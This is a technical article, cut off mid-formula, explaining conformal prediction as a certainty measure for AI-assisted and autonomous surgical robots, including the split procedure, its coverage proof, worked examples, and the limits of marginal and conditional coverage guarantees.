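# Conformal prediction as a measure of certainty in AI-assisted surgery: what the coverage guarantee promises and where it fails

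## AI in the operating room and the need for a measure of certainty

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a chosen error rate to the output of a machine-learning model. In AI-assisted surgery, such a model processes images or sensor signals from the operation and then advises the surgeon or moves an instrument. The system needs a rule for when to act on the model's output, when only to warn the surgeon, and when to stop and ask the surgeon to decide or take control (a hand-over). Any such rule requires a measure of how reliable the output is in each case. In January 2024 a group of surgical roboticists named conformal prediction as one way to get that measure.

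Most of the research concerns minimally invasive surgery, in which the surgeon works through small openings with long instruments and watches the field through an endoscope, a thin camera whose video a model can process. Robots are common in this kind of surgery. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reported that almost a quarter of US operations use a robot, with a surgeon controlling every movement. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, places most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. The autonomous systems described below are research systems.

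### Systems that advise, follow instructions or operate

An advisory system marks something on the screen or raises a warning, and moves nothing. It might outline a duct, or judge whether the surgeon has completed a safety step. Gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy) shows why surgeons might want one. Before cutting the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, the surgeon should clear the surrounding tissue until the anatomy is unmistakable, a state that surgeons call the critical view of safety. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, cite video audits that found the view correctly achieved in only 9% to 16% of operations, although guidelines recommend it. They also cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% of them to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon took the common bile duct for the cystic duct, and only 3%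 to faults of technical skill. (The analysts had videotapes of 22 operations and otherwise worked from written records, so the split is probably less exact than it looks.)

If injuries usually result from a misread image, a model that reads the image independently could help. But it could also do harm by reporting that the view is present when it is absent, which would reinforce the mistake it is meant to prevent. Mascagni and colleagues describe current work on these tools as proof of concept, with routine clinical value still some way off.

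Other systems carry out requests that the surgeon makes in words, most often about the camera. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, trained a single model on 235 demonstrations of six camera behaviours and tested it on a phantom, an artificial stand-in for the body. It succeeded every time at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, 80% of the time at finding or following an instrument tip, and 50% of the time at levelling the horizon. They used language because the right camera movement depends on what the surgeon intends to do next, which the image alone does not always show. Both the scene and the request can therefore be uncertain. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a 2025 review, describes a simple remedy for uncertainty about the request, a natural-language camera interface with feedback that confirms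 the command.

The most ambitious systems perform surgical steps themselves. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the hierarchical surgical robot transformer, which pairs two learned models. The high-level model takes in the scene and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The low-level model turns that instruction into robot motion. According to the project page (*SRT-H*, 2025), the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the person collecting the data deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

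SRT-H then completed the clipping and cutting phase of the operation on eight out of eight unseen pig gallbladders without human intervention. The organs were ex vivo (removed from the animal), and the robot did not perform the rest of the operation. Electronics360, a trade publication, noted that the robot took longer than a human surgeon. Eight successes are also limited evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeded on only 69% of gallbladders would complete eight in a row about one time in twenty.

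The risk of failure also grows with the length of a procedure. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same phase of the operation, divides it into 17 tasks. If each task succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 would succeed in only about 84% of operations. The SRT-H team addresses this by building in recovery from small errors, which seems sensible for a missed grasp but does less for a clip on the wrong duct.

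Work on live animals has since gone further. Earlier robots operated in vivo with hand-engineered planning, or learned assistive tasks such as holding tissue aside. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, and trained a model on the recordings. They then tested the model on four other rabbits, using two robot arms with electrosurgery (cutting by electric current) switched on. The model completed the operation in three of the four, in runs of 15 to 34 seconds during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

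Yee and colleagues do not claim that their system was fully autonomous. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed keys to tell the model the current phase of the operation, and could take back control at any time. The experiment consisted of one run per animal on a single day.

Regulators are still gathering information on autonomy. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration released 50 pages of draft guidance in September on what manufacturers should submit before marketing a robotic surgical device, including information on latency, instrument control, software and clinical data. The agency also scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on machines with autonomous or remote functions. According to the FDA's announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the workshop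 is meant to deepen the agency's own understanding.

### One decision, from image to surgeon

One decision in the rabbit experiment is whether to switch on the cutting current. Five times a second, the model receives an endoscope frame and the position of each instrument. It outputs a short sequence of movements, along with jaw openings and a value for the electrosurgical current.

Between that output and the tissue stand five conditions. The current flows only if

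- the output passes an activation threshold,
- two requests come in a row,
- the jaw of the cutting instrument is closed,
- the system is armed, and
- an operator interlock permits it.

Most of these safeguards are ordinary engineering interlocks. Only the threshold, combined with the repeated request, serves as a measure of certainty, and it is a weak one because the surgeon cannot tell from the value alone how often a request of that strength is wrong.

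The team first tested the model on held-out demonstrations. It fired the current wrongly at a rate of 1.9%, against a preset limit of 5%, and missed a firing at a rate of 3.2%, against a limit of 30%. The limit for wrong firings is stricter because burning the wrong tissue is worse than waiting. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* explains that a US regulator's discussion paper on generative AI devices similarly ranks a function by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, and also by how far it acts without oversight, from merely informing to full autonomy. A decision rule for surgery needs to account for both, since an error rate that is tolerable for a camera movement may be intolerable for a cut.

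But the held-out demonstrations came from the same animals as the training data, and the robot then operated on different ones. The surgeon also compared the instruments' starting position with the range seen in the demonstrations. All six measurements were within range for the first rabbit. Only four of six were for the second and third, and the model still completed both operations. Perhaps the two out-of-range measurements didn't matter, or perhaps the team was lucky; three animals are too few to tell. A useful measure of certainty would come with a rule, set in advance, for what to do when only four of six measurements are within range.

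In the complete chain, the model produces an output from the image, that output is given a measure of certainty, and a decision rule then leads to an action, a warning or a hand-over. In the rabbit experiments, the last step depended almost entirely on the surgeon. The conditions could prevent current from being delivered, but the surgeon had to notice trouble and take over.

### Why a model's own confidence carries no guarantee

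Many models already produce something that looks like a measure of certainty. A network that classifies images computes a score z for each candidate answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The formula makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to one, but it does not ensure that answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. Suppose a network distinguishes the cystic duct from the common bile duct and gives the cystic duct odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Doubling all the scores would raise the odds to 81 to 1 and the probability to 0.988. The implied chance of error would fall from 10% to about 1%, even though the network would favour the same answer in every image and so be exactly as accurate as before.

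Training rewards probabilities that match the training labels, but a large network can learn those labels almost perfectly and then keep improving its training score just by inflating its confidence. Engineers can rescale the probabilities using held-out cases. This often helps a good deal, but rescaling alone puts no limit on the error rate in new cases.

An ensemble is the other common approach. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. This catches some errors, but the networks usually learn from the same images, so they can make the same mistake. If no training video contained a particular variant of the bile duct, five networks might all give the same wrong answer, and the measured disagreement would be close to zero. The amount of disagreement also does not translate into an error rate, so whoever chooses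 the level at which the robot stops cannot tell from it alone how many errors will fall below that level.

One result from the rabbit study shows how badly a model's output can degrade, though it does not directly test the model's confidence. A second network was meant to recognise the phase of the operation from video. On the test rig, where the images differed from its training data, this network jumped to the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds. Under the endoscope used on the live animals, its estimate matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of control steps. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the estimate of a network trained on demonstration video cut the share of runs in which the robot safely reached and gripped the tissue from 81% to 25%. Each version had only 16 runs, but the difference is large. The team responded by having the surgeon identify the phase, in effect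 handing over that one decision permanently.

Yee and colleagues also found that prediction error can be the wrong quantity to measure. As they let training alter more of the image-processing network, the average error in predicting the surgeon's movements fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. A statement of certainty therefore has to be about something that matters to the patient, because even a flawless one about predicted movements would not have revealed this increase.

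### The proposal to act while confidence is high

In *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues (2024) make a measure of certainty central to their design. They propose training one large model on recordings of operations to perform many surgical tasks. The model uses the surgeon's typed command and the endoscope images to choose actions, which the robot carries out while confidence remains high. Otherwise, control returns to the surgeon. Models of this type produced only two or three actions a second at the time, but the researchers argue that slowness is less of a problem in surgery than in most robotics because the robot moves slowly, stays in one place and can use a large computer nearby.

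Schmidgall and colleagues name two ways to measure the robot's confidence. One is conservative Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, where a Q-function estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. A Q-function learned from recordings alone tends to overestimate the reward of actions that the recordings rarely contain. The conservative version lowers these estimates so that the estimated value of the robot's behaviour is a lower bound on its true value. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest showing the surgeon a certainty reading derived from this method, so that the surgeon can override a robot that stays uncertain for too long, but they don't specify how long that is. The reading also wouldn't give the probability of an error, because the method only provides a lower bound on expected reward.

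The article's other candidate is conformal prediction, which it describes as using a separate calibration set to give a set of probable outcomes instead of a single prediction. It cites earlier work on robots that ask for help, then suggests merging the two methods. The article is a perspective that reports no experiments and sets no threshold for "high" confidence. A review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, also describes shared control that shifts between surgeon and robot according to certainty.

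Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the true one at least as often as the user has chosen, say nine times in ten, provided the new case and the labelled cases in the calibration set were equally likely to have come in any order. Neither a softmax probability nor an ensemble offers this guarantee. It holds however poor the underlying model is, though a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets.

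Schmidgall and colleagues want a hand-over above all when something irregular happens, far outside anything in the training data. The coverage guarantee may no longer hold in such cases, because the calibration set may not represent the anatomy or complication involved. Their account of conformal prediction does not mention the condition on which the guarantee depends.

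## How conformal prediction turns scores into sets with guaranteed coverage

Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and several collaborators published the first versions of conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005; second edition 2022). The original procedure, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate answer in every new case, which would take far too long for a large network that processes endoscope video. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a faster version, split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once. Most users now run this version, which Schmidgall and colleagues describe for surgical robots.

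*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) collects proofs that were scattered across research papers. The proof for split conformal prediction is short enough to give in full.

### The split procedure

The user first chooses an error level α, for example 0.1 for a target coverage of 90%. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Train a model on one set of cases, and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the candidate answer y fits the model's output for the input x.
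2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in the training (the calibration set) and compute the score of the true answer in each. This gives n scores, S_1 to S_n.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate answer. The prediction set consists of all answers that score no higher than q.

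Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the simplest score for an image classifier is one minus the probability the model gives to an answer. That probability can be an ordinary softmax value, even an overconfident one, because the procedure uses the scores only to rank cases and answers.

The calibration cases have to be separate from the training cases. A network usually fits the cases it has trained on better than new ones, so reusing them for calibration would make the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. Hullman and colleagues point out that the training and calibration cases can come from different distributions. A team could train a network on pig gallbladders and calibrate it on human operations, and the guarantee would apply to human operations. If the network transferred badly from pigs to people, the prediction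 sets would be large.

A less obvious mistake is to use the calibration set twice. Suppose a team compares two models on the calibration cases, keeps the one with the smaller error, and then computes the threshold from the same cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this as an example of how the guarantee is lost. The chosen model may have done better partly by luck, so its scores on those cases can be lower than its scores on new ones.

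### Exchangeability and the rank argument

Write Z_i for a case together with its true answer. The n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

(Z_1, …, Z_{n+1}) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)).

Someone given all n + 1 cases in random order could not tell which one was new.

Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. If a researcher picks a hospital at random and then draws 20 operations at random from its archive, the operations are not independent, because they share surgeons and endoscopes, yet every order of them is equally likely. Consecutive frames of one video are usually not exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones do, which makes some orders more likely than others. Exchangeability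 can also fail when the new patient comes from a hospital that supplied no calibration cases.

To prove coverage, let S_{n+1} be the score of the true answer in the new case. Nobody knows this score when the system makes its prediction, but the proof uses only its rank. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal.

1. By construction, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when S_{n+1} is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score.
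2. This happens exactly when S_{n+1} is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If S_{n+1} is above q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is k + 1 or higher. If it is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is k or lower.
3. **This step uses exchangeability.** The training fixed the scoring rule in advance, so the rule treats all n + 1 cases alike, and exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. S_{n+1} is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
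4. The probability that its rank is k or lower is k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, which gives an upper bound as well:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper bound matters because a procedure could reach any target coverage by returning every possible answer. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage cannot exceed 91%, so the sets are not needlessly large.

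When scores can tie, the lower bound still holds because the set includes any answer that scores exactly q. The upper bound needs an extra term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues give as the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. This probability is close to zero for a score with many decimal places but can be large for a score that takes only a few values.

The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new score is ranked together with the n calibration scores. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, and using the tenth smallest score as the threshold gives a coverage of 10/11, about 91%. The ninth smallest would give only 9/11, about 82%, even though nine of the ten calibration scores are no higher than it.

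Coverage is marginal, meaning that all these probabilities are averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that coverage with one particular calibration set can fall short of the target.

### A worked example with 19 operations

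Suppose a network recognises the phase of a gallbladder removal from a single endoscope frame. Its developers have recordings of 19 operations that they did not use for training. They pick one frame at random from each, and a surgeon labels its phase. They take only one frame per operation because 19 frames from the same video would mostly provide information about one patient.

With α = 0.1, k is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest of the 19 scores is 0.72. A phase then enters the prediction set if one minus its probability is at most 0.72, so it needs a probability of at least 0.28. A frame from a new operation might give this result:

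| Phase | Probability from the network | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection around the cystic duct | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Clipping and cutting | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |
| Separating the gallbladder from the liver | 0.09 | 0.91 | no |
| Removing the gallbladder | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The set shows the surgeon that the frame is compatible with clipping as well as dissection, the most probable phase. Without the set, the system would report dissection and might not mention clipping. If no scores are tied, this procedure has a coverage of exactly 18/20, or 90%.

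Suppose the team has only eight operations. The formula gives k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all four phases. No finite threshold taken from the data would work, because the new score has a one in nine chance of being the largest of the nine. Even with the threshold at the largest calibration score, the set would miss the true phase about 11% of the time, more than the 10% the team accepts. Nine operations are just enough, because the chance of a miss is then one in ten.

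The procedure can exclude an answer only if the number of calibration cases, n, is at least 1/α − 1, which means 19 cases for an error level α of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. These numbers are hard to reach in surgery if every case has to come from a different operation. If the SRT-H team had reserved 30 of its pig gallbladders for calibration, with one case from each, the lowest usable error level would have been 1/31, or about 3%, and very little data would have remained for training.

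A calibration set of the minimum size also makes the threshold sensitive to individual errors. With nine cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest score, so one mislabelled frame could determine the size of every set the system produces.

### Intervals for numerical answers

Some surgical models predict a quantity, such as the distance an instrument will move. If f(x) is the prediction, the simplest score is the absolute residual:

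s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|

The values that score no higher than q form the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to both the direction and length of an instrument's next movement.

The interval has the same width for every input. Suppose 19 calibration cases give a threshold of 6 mm. The interval then extends 6 mm to either side of the forecast, whether the surgeon is holding the instrument still or sweeping it across the field. It might reach 90% coverage on average by covering nearly every still moment and missing many fast movements.

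One remedy is to divide the residual by σ(x), an estimate of the typical error for that kind of input. The interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is wider where the estimated error is larger. Disagreement within an ensemble has no link to an error rate by itself, but it could serve as σ(x) because the calibration cases supply that link.

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the two ends of the interval move separately. A model learns a low estimate l(x) and a high estimate u(x) for each input. The true value should fall below l(x) with probability α/2 and above u(x) with probability α/2. To learn such estimates, the model minimises the pinball loss. For a true value y, an estimate ŷ and a desired probability τ that the truth lies below the estimate, the loss is

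- τ(y − ŷ) if the estimate is too low,
- (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if the estimate is too high.

For α = 0.1, the low estimate has τ = 0.05. Training then penalizes an estimate that is too high 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes l(x) down until only about 5% of the true values lie below it. The high estimate works the same way in the other direction.

On new cases these estimates can be wrong, so the interval from l(x) to u(x) comes with no guarantee. The conformal step corrects it with the score

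s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}

The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the model's interval, which runs from l(x) to u(x), and it is negative if the value falls inside. The procedure computes q from the calibration scores in the usual way and returns the interval from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the model's interval is 2 to 5 mm for a slow movement and 10 to 25 mm for a fast one, a q of 1.5 mm gives intervals of 0.5 to 6.5 mm and 8.5 to 26.5 mm. If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and the correction narrows them.

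This method needs little extra training. Sangalli and colleagues left the main part of their trained forecasting network unchanged and trained only small added output layers for the quantiles. The coverage guarantee is the same as for the fixed-width interval, because the rank argument applies to any score finalized before calibration. The better the quantile estimates are, the more closely the interval's width follows the difficulty of the input.

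### A separate p-value for each class

The same prediction set can also be built from p-values. For a candidate answer y, the conformal p-value is

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few calibration cases fit their true answers as badly as the new case fits y. The p-value comes from an outlier test in which the suspected outlier is the new case with y as its supposed answer. The prediction set consists of all answers whose p-value exceeds α, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the threshold gives exactly the same set.

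In the example with 19 operations, clipping had a score of 0.69. At least two calibration scores are that high, so its p-value is at least 3/20 = 0.15, and it stays in the set. Separation from the liver had a score of 0.91. At most one calibration score is that high, so its p-value is at most 2/20 = 0.10, and it is left out.

A variant compares each candidate answer only with the calibration cases that truly belong to that class. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) uses it to judge whether a surgeon's instruction to a robot is ambiguous. The calibration set consists of 120 pairs of an instruction and an image, which the researchers split into ambiguous and non-ambiguous cases. For a new instruction, the system computes

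p_Amb = (1 + the number of ambiguous calibration cases scoring at least as high as the new one) / (1 + the number of ambiguous calibration cases)

and the corresponding p-value among the non-ambiguous cases.

Computing separate p-values for each class protects the rarer class. Suppose one instruction in ten is ambiguous. With a single threshold for all cases, a system could treat every ambiguous instruction as clear and still reach 90% coverage. With separate p-values, the rank argument applies within each class, so at least 90% of the truly ambiguous instructions have "ambiguous" in their set. Cases need to be exchangeable only within their class, so the guarantee still holds if surgeons give ambiguous instructions more or less often, provided that the ambiguous ones remain of the same kind.

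The drawback is that each class needs at least nine calibration cases of its own when α = 0.1. That is easy with two classes and 120 cases, but much harder with many surgical phases, some of them rare.

*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* describes its confidence metric as free of assumptions about the data distribution. The metric assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, but its p-values still depend on exchangeability. The scores come from ambiguity flags that another part of the system generates, and if these flags take only a few values, many cases will tie. The p-value formula counts equal scores, so ties raise the p-values, and the system would rule out fewer answers than it could with a finer score. For an instruction to a surgical robot, keeping too many answers is probably safer than ruling out the correct one.

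### Poor models and the size of the set

Nothing in the proof depends on the quality of the model. Consider a network that ignores the image and gives each of the four phases a probability of 0.25. Every score is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75 as well, and every set contains all four phases. Coverage is 100%, which satisfies the guarantee and is of no use to anyone. (It also exceeds the upper bound of 95% for 19 cases, because all the scores tie.)

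In a less extreme case, if a model's errors in predicting distance all doubled, the threshold and the width of every fixed-width interval would double too. Vovk and colleagues distinguish validity, meaning correct coverage, from efficiency, meaning small and informative sets. The procedure provides validity automatically, so the remaining task is to improve efficiency, mostly by improving the model and the score.

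In the earlier bile duct example, doubling the network's raw scores made it more confident but no more accurate. With two candidate answers, this overconfidence doesn't change the conformal prediction sets. Doubling changes every nonconformity score but keeps the scores in the same order, so the threshold moves with them and the sets stay the same. With three or more answers, the order can change and some sets may differ, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

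In *Conformal Prediction*, Cresswell (2025) presents the size of the set as a measure of the model's uncertainty. A set with one answer indicates a confident model, and a larger set shows the alternatives. This makes the method attractive for deciding when a robot should hand over control, but how well set size reflects uncertainty depends on the score. The guarantee only covers how often the set contains the true answer, so a score could satisfy it while giving large sets to easy frames.

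Even with the simple score in the worked example, a small set doesn't always mean the network is confident. Suppose the network is almost completely undecided about a frame and gives the four phases probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. None of them reaches the 0.28 needed for inclusion, so the set is empty. A rule that treated small sets as a sign of confidence would wrongly classify this frame as a confident prediction.

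Hullman and colleagues describe an alternative score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to and including the candidate. For the undecided frame, the four scores would be 0.27, 0.53, 0.77 and 1.00. This score needs its own threshold from the calibration set. If that threshold were 0.90, the frame would get a set of three phases instead of none.

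## What average coverage leaves open for a single decision

Conformal prediction gives each patient a prediction set, and a large set often points to a hard case. But the guaranteed 90% coverage describes the procedure over many cases, and the probability that one particular set contains the true answer can be quite different. Some medical papers still present the method as a measure of certainty for every decision. For example, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) write in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* that it provides a coverage guarantee for the population and an uncertainty score for each individual.

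The set for the nearly undecided endoscope frame was empty, so it had no chance of containing the true phase. A set with all four phases would be certain to contain it. A procedure with exactly 90% coverage can produce both sets. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can state the probability that a specific prediction set contains the true class. A reader commenting on the blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) says that conformal prediction expresses uncertainty about individual cases but does not quantify it.

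Average coverage can mislead a surgeon even if exchangeability holds. The calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance, the patient may belong to a group for which the system performs poorly, or the system may act only on a subset of cases in which errors are common.

### An unlucky calibration set

A hospital would normally calibrate a system once and then use the same threshold q for many patients. Realized coverage, the share of future cases whose true answer scores no higher than q, is then what matters. It depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set.

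Suppose the cases are independent draws from one population and no scores tie. Let F(s) be the share of the population whose true answers score at most s. Then F(S_1), …, F(S_n) are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model and whatever the score. The realized coverage is F(q), the k-th smallest of these numbers, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers has a known distribution:

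realized coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 91, so the distribution is Beta(91, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 45% of calibration sets of this size give a realized coverage below the 90% target. The spread narrows slowly as the calibration set grows:

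| Calibration cases | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.902 | 0.041 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.021 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.01% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, observed this spread in medical images. They trained a classifier on 10,000 image patches of colon tissue, covering nine tissue types, and then calibrated it repeatedly with separate small sets of patches. With ten patches per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The shortfall disappeared only when they used 200 patches per set.

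In a 2026 article in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Kladny and colleagues criticize a common selling point of conformal prediction, that its coverage guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. The guarantee holds only as an average over many calibration sets, which in practice would mean recalibrating repeatedly. A clinic that calibrates once has a single set, and its coverage may differ from that average. Kladny and colleagues warn that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

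That warning seems right, and it applies especially to surgery because each independent case may require another operation. They also claim that guarantees for a fixed calibration set become useful only when the set is very large, which seems too pessimistic. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had already shown that the split procedure (inductive is its older name) satisfies a guarantee of this kind without modification. With 200 calibration cases, the formula above gives more than 98% confidence that the realized coverage is at least 85%, which many hospitals would probably find informative.

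A team that wants more assurance can also choose a higher threshold. With 100 cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st gives a 94% chance that the realized coverage is 90% or more. This raises the average coverage to about 94%, which makes the sets larger. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) likewise adjusts the quantile to get a guarantee that remains informative with little data.

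This stricter guarantee raises the minimum number of cases. Nine are enough for an average coverage of 90%. But even if the threshold is the largest of n scores, the realized coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9^n, and bringing that probability under 10% takes at least 22 cases. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) set high-probability limits on errors in videos of gallbladder removal. They derive the same minimum of 22 cases, and a minimum of 45 for an error level of 5%.

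Checking the realized coverage afterwards adds a second source of chance, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* points out. If the realized coverage is exactly 90%, the sets will contain the true answer in about 45 of the next 50 operations, with a standard deviation of about two. A count of 42 would be weak evidence of a problem.

### Coverage within groups and for individual patients

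Even when the calibration set happens to give the promised coverage, that coverage is only an average over patients. All the misses may fall in one group, as with the ambiguous instructions to a robot. If the overall error rate is α, a group that makes up a share p of all cases can therefore have an error rate as high as α/p.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder version of this in photographs of skin lesions. They trained five networks on HAM10K, a dataset with seven kinds of lesion, and calibrated each network ten times on 500 randomly chosen images. The networks were right about 78% of the time, and coverage over all test images met the target. Coverage of ordinary moles, a frequent class, was above the target, but all six other classes fell short, melanoma among them. A dermatologist would want the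 opposite, because an overlooked melanoma does far more harm than a mole that gets a second look. (Uneven coverage of this sort also makes the average sensitive to any change in the case mix.)

A likely reason is that a network is trained on fewer examples of rare classes and gives them lower probabilities, so when the correct label is a rare class, it gets a high nonconformity score. Most of the calibration scores come from the common class, so that class largely determines the threshold.

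The ideal would be a guarantee for each input separately:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Here C(X) is the prediction set for the input X, and Y is the true answer. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful procedure can guarantee this coverage for each input under every possible distribution of the data. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) states a version of the theorem for inputs so varied that no exact input has a positive probability, which is roughly true of endoscope images. For almost every such input, a procedure with this guarantee must include each possible answer, however implausible, with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the answer is a number, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

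The proof compares two populations that the available data cannot distinguish:

1. Pick an image x and any answer y. Take a neighbourhood of x so small that only one image in a million falls inside it.
2. Imagine a second population that matches the real one everywhere except in this neighbourhood, where the true answer is always y.
3. A team with 1,000 labelled cases has a 99.9% chance of having none from the neighbourhood. Its data would then look the same in both populations.
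4. In the second population, the guarantee requires sets for images in the neighbourhood to contain y at least 90% of the time. The procedure almost always works from the same data in both populations, so its sets must contain y nearly as often in the real one.

Shrinking the neighbourhood closes the small remaining gap, and since y could be any answer, the conclusion holds for all of them. One procedure achieves exact conditional coverage but is useless to a surgeon. It ignores the image, returns every possible answer nine times in ten, and returns nothing the tenth time.

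The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold without assumptions. If similar images usually have similar answers, a good model and a good score can come close to equal coverage, and Vovk recommends aiming for this approximation when there is enough data. But any claim to have reached it rests on that assumption or on measurements, not on the coverage theorem.

Barber and colleagues (2021) asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee, with coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share p of cases, however the group is defined. A crude way to do this is to run the ordinary procedure with an error level of αp. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share p, that group's error rate is αp/p = α. They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. For groups as small as 5% of patients and α = 0.1, the crude method needs an error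 level of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration cases and will often produce very large prediction sets.

The team can still guarantee coverage within each of a few groups if it names them in advance and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies inside each group, as it did for ambiguous and clear instructions. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* suggests that the sets can stay small. With separate calibration for each class and a 90% target, overall coverage on test images from the same source was 90.4%, and the sets contained 1.56 answers on average.

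The main drawback of calibrating each group separately is that it requires more data. If a team divides 200 calibration cases equally among four groups, each group has 50, and the chance that its realized coverage falls below 85% is 11%, compared with 1.5% for all 200 cases together. Combining two sexes, three age bands, four hospitals and the presence or absence of inflammation makes 48 groups, and nine cases in each would require 432 operations, before allowing for rare combinations. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a team with that many labelled cases might do better to use them to improve the classifier.

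Groups can also overlap. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a partial way round the impossibility theorem, in which the user chooses functions h of the input and requires

E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

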